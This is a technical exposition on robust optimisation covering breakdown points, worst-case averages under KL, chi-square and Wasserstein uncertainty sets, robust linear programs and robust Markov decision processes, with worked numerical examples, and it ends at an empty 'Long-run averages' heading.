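In the noiseless game of the previous section, nature would gain nothing at d = 0 until θ fell below SΣ. Here it gains sooner because it can make the noise more variable as well as shift its average. The penalised value rises slowly, so it is a poor warning that the value will become infinite. At θ = 1.01 it is only 2.33, although the worst-case distribution has 101 times the nominal variance. The mean-plus-variance approximation is a worse warning still, at 0.75.

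Peter Whittle called this point "neurotic breakdown". *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a lecture note based on his work, describes a decision-maker so pessimistic that her fear of uncertainty overrides everything she knows about how the noise normally behaves. Stanford's *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator*, a set of lecture slides, extends the analysis to many steps. A matrix version of θ > SΣ, which is the positive-definiteness test from the previous section, must hold at every step. Above the breakdown point, risk aversion can be worthwhile. In the slides' example, optimising for θ = 0.5 instead of the plain average raises the mean cost from 0.320 to 0.386 but lowers the standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.348.

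The lecture note's main example ends with a threshold that is too lax. An object lies at distance x from its target, a control u moves it to x − u + w, and the cost is ½[Ru² + S(x − u + w)²]. The note's parameter is the inverse of θ. In terms of θ, its formula for the best control is

u = Sx/(S + R − SRΣ/θ),

and the note puts breakdown where this becomes infinite, at θ = SRΣ/(R + S). With R = S = Σ = 1, that is 0.5. But the controller chooses u before the noise arrives, so the integral above still applies and is infinite for every u once θ reaches 1. At θ = 0.8, the formula gives u = 1.33x, a plausible-looking overcorrection with no optimum behind it. The note's expression for the cost then contains the logarithm of a negative number.

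The note's earlier condition for the integral to be finite, θ > SΣ, implies that θ is above the laxer threshold, but the note wrongly states the converse. The laxer threshold applies to the game in which nature moves first, as in the single-step example of the previous section.

The controller can also bring breakdown closer by adding random noise to its own actions, as Lleo and Runggaldier's controller does to imitate exploration in reinforcement learning. In the one-step problem, adding noise of variance Ξ raises the breakdown point from SΣ to S(Σ + Ξ), because nature can distort the added noise as well.

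### A fixed budget of KL divergence

With a budget r for the divergence and no penalty, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case average is the smallest value of

θr + θ log E₀[exp(C/θ)]

over all positive θ. It is finite as long as E₀[exp(C/θ)] is finite for at least one θ.

Suppose claims follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the chance of a claim above t is exp(−t). Multiplying the density by exp(C/θ) and normalising gives another exponential distribution with a larger mean m. Its divergence from the nominal distribution is m − 1 − log m. Setting this equal to r and solving for m gives the worst-case mean.

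| KL radius r | Worst-case average claim | Corresponding weight θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 3.15 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 1.08 |

The penalty form breaks down at θ = 1. The budget form has no breakdown point, because even a huge radius r corresponds to a θ slightly above 1. At a premium of 2, the insurer accepts the risk when r = 0.1 and declines it when r = 1, but it would accept the risk at any radius if the premium were high enough.

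Now suppose claims follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a claim above t is 1/(4t²) for t above ½. The average is again 1, but the worst-case average is infinite at every positive radius. Under the nominal distribution, a claim above 500,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising this to one in ten thousand, while keeping the relative probabilities of claims on each side of that threshold the same, increases the average claim from 1 to about 101. The KL divergence of this change is only 0.0017. A higher threshold gives the same average with a smaller divergence. Raising the chance of a claim above 500 million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁷, for example, gives a divergence of about 0.0000024.

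The same method fails for exponential claims. Adding 100 to the average through claims above t requires raising their probability to about 100/t. The divergence is roughly this new probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the original probability. For exponential claims this logarithm is about t, so the divergence stays near 100 however large t is. For Pareto claims the logarithm grows only like log t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

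*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result in a study of how developers fine-tune language models. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, the chance of exceeding t multiplied by exp(st) goes to infinity as t grows. Within an arbitrarily small KL divergence of any heavy-tailed distribution, there are distributions with arbitrarily large means. If the distribution is light-tailed, a bound on the divergence also bounds the mean. Lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed by this definition, even though their mean and variance are finite.

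Shrinking the radius can't make the worst-case average finite because, as Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) explain in *What's in a ball?*, a small ball allows the same range of tail behaviour as a large one. For example, take a second Pareto distribution in which the chance of a claim above t is 1/(2t), so that the average is infinite. Its KL divergence from the insurer's nominal model is 0.31. A mixture that gives it 1% of the weight and the nominal model 99% still has an infinite average, but its divergence is at most 0.0031. Smaller weights on the second distribution bring the mixture arbitrarily close to the nominal model, and the average stays infinite.

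An insurer that can decline the risk does so at any premium and any positive radius, so the solution is uninformative. If a contract obliges the insurer to keep at least 5% of the risk, the breakdown point is a radius of zero.

Normal noise can produce heavy-tailed costs if the cost grows fast enough with the noise. When the noise has variance σ² and the cost is proportional to it, E₀[exp(C/θ)] is finite for every θ. Kuhn and colleagues show that when the cost equals the noise, the worst-case mean at radius r is σ√(2r). When the cost is the square of the noise, the penalty form is infinite for θ at or below a positive threshold, but the budget form stays finite. When the cost is the fourth power of the noise, both forms are infinite at every positive θ and r, as they are for Pareto claims.

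Software can easily report a finite worst-case average when the true one is infinite. If the nominal distribution is empirical, a KL ball can only change the weights of claims already in the data, so the worst-case average never exceeds the largest of them. With 100 different past claims, the worst-case distribution puts all its weight on the largest once r reaches log 100, about 4.6, and a larger radius changes nothing. Likewise, an estimate of E₀[exp(C/θ)] from a million simulated Pareto claims is always finite, though the true value is infinite. The reported worst case then depends mostly on the largest claim that happened to be in the sample.

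### What other distances allow

The chi-square divergence is the nominal average of (L − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a chi-square budget of r can raise the average cost by at most the square root of r times the nominal variance. For Pareto claims with mean 1 and a chance of exceeding t that falls like 1/t³, the variance is 1/3, and the worst-case average is 1.18 at r = 0.1 and 1.58 at r = 1. The penalty form has no breakdown point either, since the increase is at most the variance divided by 4θ. For the earlier Pareto claims, whose tail falls like 1/t², both the variance and the worst-case average are infinite for every r > 0.

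Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a budget r, the worst case comes from moving the share r of probability with the lowest costs to the outcome with the highest cost. Kuhn and colleagues give the resulting average cost as r times the largest possible cost plus (1 − r) times the average cost of the remaining outcomes. This is infinite whenever the cost has no upper limit, so even exponentially distributed claims have an infinite worst-case average.

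Reversing the two distributions in the KL divergence has a similar effect. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) note in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that the reversed version, called Burg entropy, lets nature move some probability to any outcome, however extreme. At r = 0.1, nature can move about 9.5%.

The Wasserstein distance of order p between two distributions is the p-th root of the smallest average of (distance moved)^p that turns one into the other. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ therefore includes distributions formed by moving a share (ρ/D)^p of the central distribution's probability by a distance D, for any large D. This adds about ρ^p·C(D)/D^p to the average loss, where C(D) is the loss at distance D. If C(D) grows faster than D^p, the addition has no upper limit, so the worst-case average is infinite for any ρ > 0.

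Gao and Kleywegt prove a formula for the exact worst-case average. It is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λρ^p + E₀[ max over z of { C(z) − λ·d(z, z₀)^p } ],

where z₀ is the original outcome, z is the one nature moves it to, and d is the distance between them. The inner maximum can be finite only if λ is at least the ratio of cost to distance^p far from the nominal outcomes. Since λ is the weight in the penalty form, this ratio is the breakdown point. For a cost of z² and p = 2 it is 1, whatever the nominal variance. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the breakdown point of a squared cost is proportional to the variance.

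For the insurer's claims, an order-1 ball of radius ρ gives a worst-case average of 1 + ρ, whether the claims are exponential or Pareto. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves more generally that, for convex costs, the worst-case average is the sample average plus the radius times the cost's steepest slope.

With a squared cost, by contrast, the order of the Wasserstein distance determines whether the worst-case average is finite. Suppose the nominal outcome is zero and the radius is 0.1. Under order 1, the set includes distributions that place a share 0.1/D of the probability at D and the rest at zero. Their average cost is 0.1·D, which grows without limit as D does. Under order 2, the average can't exceed 0.01. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) states that an order of at least q +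 1 guarantees a finite bound if differences in the cost's slope grow no faster than distance^q, for q above 1.

*A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) recommends order 1 for costs that grow linearly, arguing that a higher order would in effect reduce the set to the nominal distribution. The insurer's problem is a counterexample. An order-2 ball of radius ρ still contains the distribution in which every claim is larger by ρ, so the worst-case average is again 1 + ρ.

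In the table, the cost is never negative and has a finite nominal average. The Wasserstein row also requires that outcomes can lie arbitrarily far away, that the cost is bounded on every bounded region, and that the nominal average of distance^p is finite.

| Uncertainty set | Condition for a finite worst-case average | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball | E₀[exp(C/θ)] is finite for some θ | Making an outcome L times likelier uses only log L of the budget per unit of probability, so high costs must be exponentially rare |
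| Chi-square ball | The cost has a finite nominal variance | The same change uses about L per unit of probability, which is much more than log L for rare outcomes |
| Total variation ball | The cost has an upper limit | Nature can move a fixed share of probability to any outcome, however rare |
| Wasserstein ball of order p | The cost grows no faster than distance^p | Moving probability a distance D uses D^p of the budget per unit |

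None of these conditions depends on the radius. If a condition holds, the worst-case average is finite at every radius, and if it fails, the average is infinite at every radius above zero. An infinite worst case in the budget form is therefore a sign that the modeller has chosen the wrong kind of set for the cost, which making the set smaller won't fix.

A badly chosen distance can also force the modeller to use a set that is too large, even when every cost is finite. Gao and Kleywegt give the example of a picture taken with a device that loses contrast. They compare the grey levels in the recorded picture with those in the true picture and in one too dark to make out. The KL divergence from the recorded picture is 5.05 for the true picture and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball that includes the true picture also includes the dark one. The order-1 Wasserstein distance is 30.7 for the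 true picture and 84.0 for the dark one, so a ball of radius 31 includes only the true picture of the two. KL divergence compares the frequency of each grey level separately, without accounting for how similar neighbouring levels are.

### Repairs for heavy tails

One repair is to cut off the nominal distribution at some maximum T. All the KL worst cases are then finite, but their values depend on T. For the original Pareto claims and a KL radius of 0.1, the worst-case average is more than 8 if T is 1,000 and more than 3,000 if T is a million, though the nominal average is almost exactly 1 in both cases. Kruse and colleagues object that the choice of T is always somewhat arbitrary. This objection doesn't apply if the contract itself caps claims at, say, 100, because the cap is then part of the actual cost. With such a cap, all the sets in the table give finite answers.

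Paul Glasserman and Xingbo Xu proposed replacing KL divergence with a polynomial divergence, the nominal average of (L^α − 1)/(α(α − 1)) with α above 1. At α = 2, it is half the chi-square divergence. The worst-case average is finite if C^(α/(α−1)) has a finite nominal average, so the modeller can choose α to suit the tail. Suppose the chance of a claim above t falls like t^(−β), where β is the tail index. The average claim is finite only if β is above 1. Kruse and colleagues show that a polynomial ball around this model contains power laws with tail indices above β(α − 1)/α. For β = 3, these indices are above 1.5 if α = 2 and above 2.25 if α = 4. If α is 1.5 or less, the worst-case average is again infinite.

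But a polynomial ball excludes most ways in which the nominal model could be wrong about extreme events. Around a lognormal model with α = 2, the ball contains other lognormal models only if the variance of their logarithm is less than twice the nominal one, and it contains no power laws. An insurer who fits a lognormal model therefore gets no protection at any radius if claims really follow a Pareto distribution. Kruse and colleagues point out that limited data are rarely enough to determine which kind of heavy tail is correct, so this is the error such an insurer has most reason to worry about.

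They propose a new divergence that lies between these two, constructed from the tail of the nominal model and a number q above 1. Roughly speaking, the ball then includes models for which the average of C^q is finite and excludes the rest. A ball around a lognormal model can therefore include power laws but no models with an infinite average. The worst case is finite for lognormal models and for heavy-tailed Weibull models, another common choice for extreme events. They apply the method to a Weibull model of a solar flare, for which KL divergence gives an infinite worst case.

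This repair needs a new divergence for each type of nominal model, and the modeller has to choose q as well as the radius. In the solar flare example, different pairs of radius and q give the same worst-case average, so the modeller can't tell from the average alone which pair is right. Kruse and colleagues think a risk engineer usually has some idea of a realistic q but finds the radius harder to set. A later section discusses the problem of setting the radius.

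A Wasserstein ball avoids infinite averages for the insurer, but its worst-case probability of an extreme claim depends little on what the data show about such claims. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) studies the worst-case probability of exceeding a high threshold. In an order-1 ball of radius ρ with ordinary distance, the largest probability of a claim above t is about ρ/t for large t, for any nominal tail index above 1. If the nominal model is a Pareto distribution with probability 1/t³ of a claim above t, a claim above 1,000 has a nominal probability of one in a billion, but at ρ = 0.1 the worst case is about one in ten thousand. In balls based on KL divergence and similar measures, the worst-case tail depends more on the nominal tail.

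A distribution whose tail fell like ρ/t would have an infinite average, yet the worst-case average in the same ball is only ρ above the nominal one. The two results are consistent because the worst-case tail probability is found separately for each threshold. One distribution can use the whole radius ρ to move claims past 1,000, and another can use it to move them past a million, but no single distribution in the ball is the worst at every threshold. The ball may be quite mild for an insurer who sets premiums by the average claim, but far too pessimistic for one who sets reserves by the chance of a very large claim.

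## Linear programs, portfolios and regression: infeasible and uninformative answers

Linear programs optimise a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Their uncertainty sets are usually bounded, so every decision has a finite worst case. But once the set exceeds a certain radius, either no decision meets the constraints for every value in the set, or the best decision is to do nothing.

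Ignoring the uncertainty isn't safe either, because the optimum of a linear program lies on the boundary of its feasible region. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (Tanaka, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a standard library of linear programs in which slight changes to the data made optimal solutions violate their constraints.

### The robust counterpart of a constraint

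Let x be a list of amounts and a the list of gains per unit, so that the total gain is a'x. Requiring a'x ≥ b for every a in the uncertainty set imposes infinitely many constraints. The modeller replaces them with a single constraint, called the robust counterpart, which requires the smallest value of a'x over the set to be at least b.

In a box, each gain aᵢ can differ from its nominal value by at most dᵢ. Nature lowers every gain on which x has a positive amount and raises every gain on which it has a negative one, so the counterpart is

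a₀'x − (d₁|x₁| + … + dₙ|xₙ|) ≥ b,

where a₀ is the nominal list.

An ellipsoid contains the lists a₀ + δΣ^½v, where v has length at most 1, the matrix Σ sets the shape and δ is the radius. Nature does most damage by pointing v in the direction opposite to Σ^½x, which gives

a₀'x − δ‖Σ^½x‖ ≥ b.

Standard solvers handle both forms quickly.

### When the set includes a model with no signal

To find the radius at which the ellipsoid rules out any guaranteed gain, write y = Σ^½x. The guaranteed gain is then (Σ^(−½)a₀)'y − δ‖y‖, which is at most

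(‖Σ^(−½)a₀‖ − δ)‖y‖.

The two are equal when y points in the same direction as Σ^(−½)a₀, meaning x is proportional to Σ⁻¹a₀. So some x has a positive guaranteed gain only if δ is below ‖Σ^(−½)a₀‖.

Suppose two projects have nominal gains of 1 and 2 per unit, and independent errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. Each gain is two standard deviations above zero, so the threshold is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. In the table, the decision-maker can commit at most one unit in total and can't commit negative amounts.

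| Radius δ | Amount in project 1 | Amount in project 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2.8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She commits the whole unit while δ is below the threshold and nothing once δ is above it. If she must guarantee a gain of 0.4, the problem becomes infeasible once δ passes 2. Without the one-unit limit, she could guarantee any gain while δ is below 2.83 but no positive gain once δ reaches 2.83, like the investor who can borrow freely. Tanaka and colleagues describe both the infeasible constraint and the solution x = 0, and call the problem meaningless in the second case.

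At the threshold, the ellipsoid reaches the origin, a = 0, where neither project gains anything. The same condition applies to any closed, bounded and convex uncertainty set. If the set contains the origin, no decision guarantees a gain, because every decision gains zero there. If it doesn't, a plane separates the set from the origin, and the direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing towards the set, is a decision with a positive gain under every model. When x can't be negative, the guarantee fails if the set contains any model in which no project has a positive gain, so failure may occur with a smaller set. For gains of 2 and 1, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls from 2.24 to 2.

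The shape of the set matters as well as its radius. A box that lets each gain in the table's example fall by δ standard deviations reaches the origin at δ = 2. With 100 independent projects, each with a gain two standard deviations above zero, the threshold is still 2 for the box but 20 for the ellipsoid, because the box lets every project do as badly as possible at once, while the ellipsoid limits the sum of the squared errors.

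In finance, the threshold is the highest attainable Sharpe ratio. Let a be a list of excess returns (returns above that of cash), and let Σ be their covariance matrix. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio x is its average excess return divided by its standard deviation, a₀'x/‖Σ^½x‖. Its maximum is ‖Σ^(−½)a₀‖, so an investor who is free to hold cash does so whenever δ exceeds this value.

Usually the investor is unsure about the average returns, which she estimates from T years of data. The covariance matrix of her estimates is Σ/T, so the threshold is √T times the annual Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normal with a known covariance matrix, the ellipsoid that covers the true averages with 95% confidence has a radius of 2.45 for two assets and 4.28 for ten. With an estimated best Sharpe ratio of 0.5, she needs about 24 years of data on two assets, or 73 years on ten, before this ellipsoid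 excludes the origin. She holds cash whenever the ellipsoid contains the origin, which is also when a test at the 5% level fails to reject the hypothesis that every average excess return is zero.

Forbidding cash doesn't make the answer more informative. Suppose the amounts in the two-project example must add up to exactly 1. As δ grows, the penalty δ‖Σ^½x‖ outweighs the nominal gain, and the amounts approach 0.8 and 0.2, the minimum-variance mix, whatever the nominal gains are.

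For problems made up of yes-or-no choices, Chassein and Goerigk give a method for listing every solution that appears as the uncertainty set grows. It starts with the solutions for the smallest and largest sets, finds the size at which their worst-case costs are equal, and solves the problem at that size. If a third solution does better there, the method compares it with each of the first two in the same way; otherwise it stops. When every cost has the same possible error, there are at most as many different solutions as there are choices. When the possible errors differ, the number of solutions to a shortest-path problem can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. If the list is short, the decision-maker can compare the solutions before choosing the size of the set, and see at what size the nominal costs stop affecting the decision.

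### Regression on groups that disagree

The origin plays the same role in a form of regression designed for data from different sources. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Magging*, consider groups of observations in which the same predictors have different effects. They look for a single list of coefficients β that explains as much variance as possible in the worst group. If b is the true list for a group and Σ is now the covariance matrix of the predictors, β explains

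2β'Σb − β'Σβ,

which is the reduction in expected squared error compared with predicting zero.

For a fixed β, this expression is linear in b, so the worst case stays the same if nature may also choose any weighted average of the groups' coefficients, meaning any point in their convex hull. The game now has a saddle point, so the order of moves doesn't matter. If nature moves first, the best reply to b is β = b, and the explained variance is b'Σb. Nature therefore chooses the point in the hull closest to zero, with squared distance measured by b'Σb. This point is the solution, and Bühlmann and Meinshausen call its coefficients the maximin effects.

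Suppose two predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. One group has coefficients (1, 2) and another has (1, −1). The estimate is the point closest to the origin on the line segment between them, (1, 0), which keeps the effect the groups share and drops the one whose sign differs. It explains one unit of variance in each group. If a third group has coefficients (−1, 0), the triangle formed by the three points contains the origin, so the estimate becomes (0, 0), even though the predictors are strongly related to the outcome in every group.

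Bühlmann and Meinshausen point out that adding a group either leaves the estimate unchanged or moves it towards zero, which they describe as excellent robustness with respect to breakdown. Their claim is correct in the robust-statistics sense of breakdown, but a single bad group can still make the estimate useless. If the new group's coefficients are any negative multiple of the current estimate, the origin lies between the two and the new estimate is exactly zero.

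Minimising the largest regret across groups avoids this. A group's regret is the variance its own coefficients explain minus the variance β explains. For the three groups, the result is β = (0.5, 0.5). Zero has no special status under this criterion, but the guarantee is weaker, because in the third group these coefficients predict worse than coefficients of zero.

### Parameters that cannot be negative

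Some sets reach the origin only because they include impossible values. Prices, power demand and sunshine are positive, but a large enough box or ellipsoid around them contains zero and negative values. Tanaka and colleagues propose a set that never does. They divide each parameter by its nominal value to get a ratio z, and measure the deviation by

z − ln z − 1,

which is zero at z = 1 and goes to infinity as z approaches zero. For a single parameter, a radius of 1 allows values between 16% and 315% of the nominal one, and a radius of 3 allows values between 1.9% and 575%.

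Suppose a product has a nominal gain of 1 per unit and the producer must guarantee a total gain of 1. She needs 6.3 units at a radius of 1 and 54 units at a radius of 3. If she can make only 10, the problem becomes infeasible at a radius of about 1.4. Tanaka and colleagues prove that the worst-case value of such a parameter tends to zero as the radius grows, so their set only delays infeasibility.

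They tested the set on a day's schedule for household solar panels and a battery. The household can't take more power from the panels than the sunshine provides, so if the set included negative sunshine, no schedule would be feasible, even one that bought all its power from the grid. They used sunshine data from March 2022 to plan for March 2023. In the worst hour of the day, the nominal schedule overdrew the panels by an average of 42.3% of their expected output. The robust schedules reduced this to below 40.5% and cut costs by just over 1.1%. The improvement is small, and they compared the robust schedules only with the nominal one, so the test doesn't show that the new set works better than a modest ellipsoid.

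Excluding negative sunshine from the ellipsoid would also restore feasibility for this schedule, although at a large radius the household would plan to use no solar power. Excluding negative gains wouldn't help the producer, because the set would still contain a gain of zero.

### The radius of robust feasibility

When several constraints must hold together, they can become infeasible long before any one of them does. Goberna, Jeyakumar and two co-authors give a formula for the limit in *Robust Solutions to Multi-Objective Linear Programs with Uncertain Data*. Write each constraint aⱼ'x ≥ bⱼ as a point (aⱼ, bⱼ), and let nature move every point by a distance of up to α. The limit on α, the radius of robust feasibility, is

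ρ = the shortest distance from the origin to H.

The set H contains every weighted average of the nominal points, and every point that has the same a as one of these averages but a lower b.

Any x that satisfies all the constraints also satisfies their averages. If an average (a, b) is subtracted from every constraint, that average becomes "0 times x is at least 0", and a slightly larger shift gives the kind of impossible constraint described in the first section. The theorem also includes the points below the averages because subtracting only part of a positive b is enough to create this contradiction. It states that no smaller shift can make the constraints infeasible.

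For the constraints −2x ≥ 0 and x ≥ −3, the points are (−2, 0) and (1, −3). Weighting them by 2/3 and 1/3 gives (−1, −1), the closest point of H to the origin. Its distance is √2, the limit quoted for this example in the first section. *Calculating Radius of Robust Feasibility of Uncertain Linear Conic Programs* also gives the limits when the radii differ. If the modeller knows the second constraint exactly, the limit for the first is 1.90, and if she knows the first exactly, the limit for the second is 3.

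The largest radius at which the robust problem remains feasible can be zero even though the nominal problem has a solution. The constraints x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 together allow only x = 0, and the slightest error in their numbers can leave no solution. A modeller who writes an exact balance as two inequalities and then adds uncertainty to each gets an infeasible problem at every positive radius. If some x satisfies every nominal constraint with slack, the largest feasible radius is above zero.

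The value of ρ also depends on the units. Multiplying every constraint by 10 doesn't change which x satisfy the nominal problem, but makes ρ ten times larger. Goberna, Jeyakumar and colleagues (2022), in *The radius of robust feasibility of uncertain mathematical programs*, give rescaled versions for constraints with different units.

Their survey also shows how the minimum rises as α approaches its limit. The example minimises x² for x between 0 and 2, when every number in the two constraints can be off by α. The allowed x then run from α/(1 − α) to (2 − α)/(1 + α), and at α = 0.5 only x = 1 is left. The minimum of x² is (α/(1 − α))², which is 0.25 at α = 0.333, 0.5 at 0.414, 0.75 at 0.464 and 1 at the limit. Protecting against errors two thirds as large as the limit therefore raises the minimum to only a quarter of its largest value. Because the minimum stays finite at the limit, its rise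 is a weaker warning sign than in the control problems, where the objective went to infinity.

### Soyster's box and the budget Γ

The box, from a 1973 note by A. L. Soyster, keeps a linear program linear but protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once, which may be extremely unlikely. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) instead set a budget Γ for how many coefficients in a constraint can take their worst values at once. With Γ = 0 the constraint is nominal, and with Γ equal to the number of uncertain coefficients it is Soyster's.

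For a whole number Γ, nature attacks where it hurts most, so the protection subtracted from a₀'x is the sum of the Γ largest values of dᵢ|xᵢ|. This equals the smallest value, over all π ≥ 0, of

Γπ + the sum of max(dᵢ|xᵢ| − π, 0),

which a solver can write with linear constraints. The formula also covers fractional Γ, where one further coefficient deviates part of the way. *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) notes another advantage of this form. A solver can find the best robust path by trying a limited list of values for π and solving an ordinary shortest-path problem for each.

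Bertsimas and Sim give an example of a portfolio of 150 assets. The estimated return rises evenly from 15.03% for the first asset to 20% for the last, while the possible error rises from 2.4 to 29 percentage points. Solving their problem for different budgets gives the following portfolios.

| Budget Γ | Assets held | Estimated return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the last | 20.0% | 20.0% |
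| 5 | the last 88 | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| 20 | all 150 | 16.8% | 14.7% |
| 40 | all 150 | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| 150 (the box) | only the first | 15.0% | 12.7% |

The price of robustness is the estimated return that the investor gives up, here 1.6 percentage points at Γ = 5 and 5 points for the box. The box removes any reason to diversify, since spreading money doesn't help if every asset has its worst return. The portfolio switches to the first asset when Γ passes about 40.1, and raising the budget further changes nothing. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that such thresholds exist in a class of planning problems. A user who tries only budgets of 50, 100 and 150 here would wrongly conclude that Γ has no effect.

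If the errors are independent and symmetric, Bertsimas and Sim's bound limits the chance of missing the guaranteed return to exp(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients. For 150 assets and Γ = 30, this limit is 5% and the guaranteed return is 13.7%. The bound fails if the errors have a common cause. At Γ = 30, the portfolio holds each asset in inverse proportion to its possible error, so a market fall breaks the guarantee if it takes every return more than a fifth of the way to its worst value.

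The budget also doesn't help when a constraint has only one uncertain coefficient, such as a requirement to meet one town's demand, because Γ = 1 already lets that coefficient reach its worst value. If each of 50 towns has its own constraint, all 50 demands can be at their worst together, as in Soyster's box.

For any budget Γ above zero, the uncertainty set still contains the origin if the intervals are wide enough. Lowering a positive gain to zero uses an amount of the budget equal to the nominal gain divided by its largest possible error. The set contains the origin when each amount is at most 1 and their sum is at most Γ. In the two-project example with errors of up to δ standard deviations, a budget of 1 raises the threshold for δ from 2 to 4.

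*Plant-wide byproduct gas distribution under uncertainty in iron and steel industry*, a 2023 scheduling model for a steelworks, shows how interval width and Γ interact. The researchers built the intervals from forecast quantiles and varied Γ for each gas from 0 to 8, where 8 gives the full box. Costs rose with Γ at every quantile, but they were highest and rose fastest at the 1% quantile. The researchers chose the 5% quantile and Γ = 4. *A Certifying MCKP Framework for Γ-Robust Discrete Pricing* (2026) limits how many products can have their worst demand at once. It also restricts the width of the intervals directly by keeping every demand above zero, which excludes any model in which nobody buys anything.

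## Robust Markov decision processes: shorter horizons and jumps in long-run averages

A Markov decision process models repeated decisions in which each decision affects the situation the decision-maker faces next. There are finitely many states and actions. In state s, the decision-maker takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state. The transition law for s and a gives the probability of each next state. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, scores a policy by its expected discounted return. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

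In the robust version, the uncertainty set contains transition laws and nature picks the worst. The set is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can choose the law for each state and action separately, from its own set P(s, a), whatever it chooses elsewhere. The best guaranteed return v(s) from state s then satisfies the robust Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · min over p in P(s, a) of p·v },

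where p·v is the average of v over the next state under p. To solve it, a program starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, use the fact that each round shrinks the largest gap between two guesses by at least the factor γ, so every starting guess leads to the same solution.

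In the linear control problems, costs could grow without limit along with the state. In a discounted Markov decision process with rewards between 0 and 1, every policy has a return between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) under every transition law, so no uncertainty set makes the worst case infinite. With γ = 0.99, the upper limit is 100. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) describes the standard equivalence between a discounted problem and an undiscounted one that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The return stays bounded because nature can't change that probability.

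The solution can still be uninformative. Suppose the set contains every possible transition law. The worst-case law then always moves the process to the state with the lowest value, whatever the action. The best action in each state is therefore the one with the highest immediate reward, regardless of what the decision-maker has learned about transitions.

### Contamination and the effective horizon

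Contamination sets lie between the nominal model and this extreme, and they have an exact solution. In these sets, nature replaces a fraction δ of each nominal transition law p₀ with any distribution q, so the law becomes (1 − δ)p₀ + δq. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends them for systems with occasional random disturbances or attacks.

Nature puts all of q on the state with the lowest value, which turns the Bellman equation into

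v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − δ) p₀·v } + γδ · min v.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. Let w solve the ordinary problem with the nominal laws and discount factor γ(1 − δ). Substitution shows that v equals w plus the constant γδ·min w/(1 − γ). The two problems therefore have the same optimal policies, as *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) also proves.

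The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on all future steps, 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). The last column of the table gives the weighted value of a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away.

| Fraction δ | Discount factor γ(1 − δ) | Effective horizon | Value of 10 in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 100 steps | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 steps | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.891 | 9 steps | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 2 steps | below 0.00001 |
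| 1 | 0 | 1 step | 0 |

Suppose a robot can either collect a reward of 1 now and stop, or walk down a 20-step corridor to collect 10. It walks if δ is 0.01 and takes the immediate reward if δ is 0.1. At δ = 0.1 it would walk 10 steps for the larger reward, so the nominal model still affects its choice. At δ = 1 only the immediate reward counts.

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* takes the result as a sign that contamination sets have limited use. A modeller could get the same policy by lowering γ in an ordinary problem, and the set doesn't distinguish doubtful transitions from well-known ones. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) adds that the shorter horizon is only for finding the policy. The modeller should keep the original γ when testing the policy or setting a minimum standard for it.

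If a requirement must hold under every model in the uncertainty set, an oversized set can make it impossible to meet. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) study such requirements in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, for instance that a drone doesn't run out of battery. Suppose a policy must guarantee a discounted total of 20 from a utility of at most 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. If the set includes a model that moves the process into a permanent state with no utility with probability δ at each step, the guarantee can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99(1 − δ)). This falls below 20 once δ passes about 0.04. Wang, Miao and Zou avoid the problem by assuming that some policy meets the requirement with slack. Their upper bound on the weight the algorithm gives the requirement is inversely proportional to that slack, so it goes to infinity as the slack disappears.

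Sets based on KL divergence, by contrast, let nature change the probabilities only of moves that are possible under the nominal model. Making a move with nominal probability p certain requires a divergence of log(1/p). Once the radius is large enough to make even the least likely of these moves certain, nature can choose any possible next state. The policy then depends on which moves are possible but not on their nominal probabilities.

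### Long-run averages

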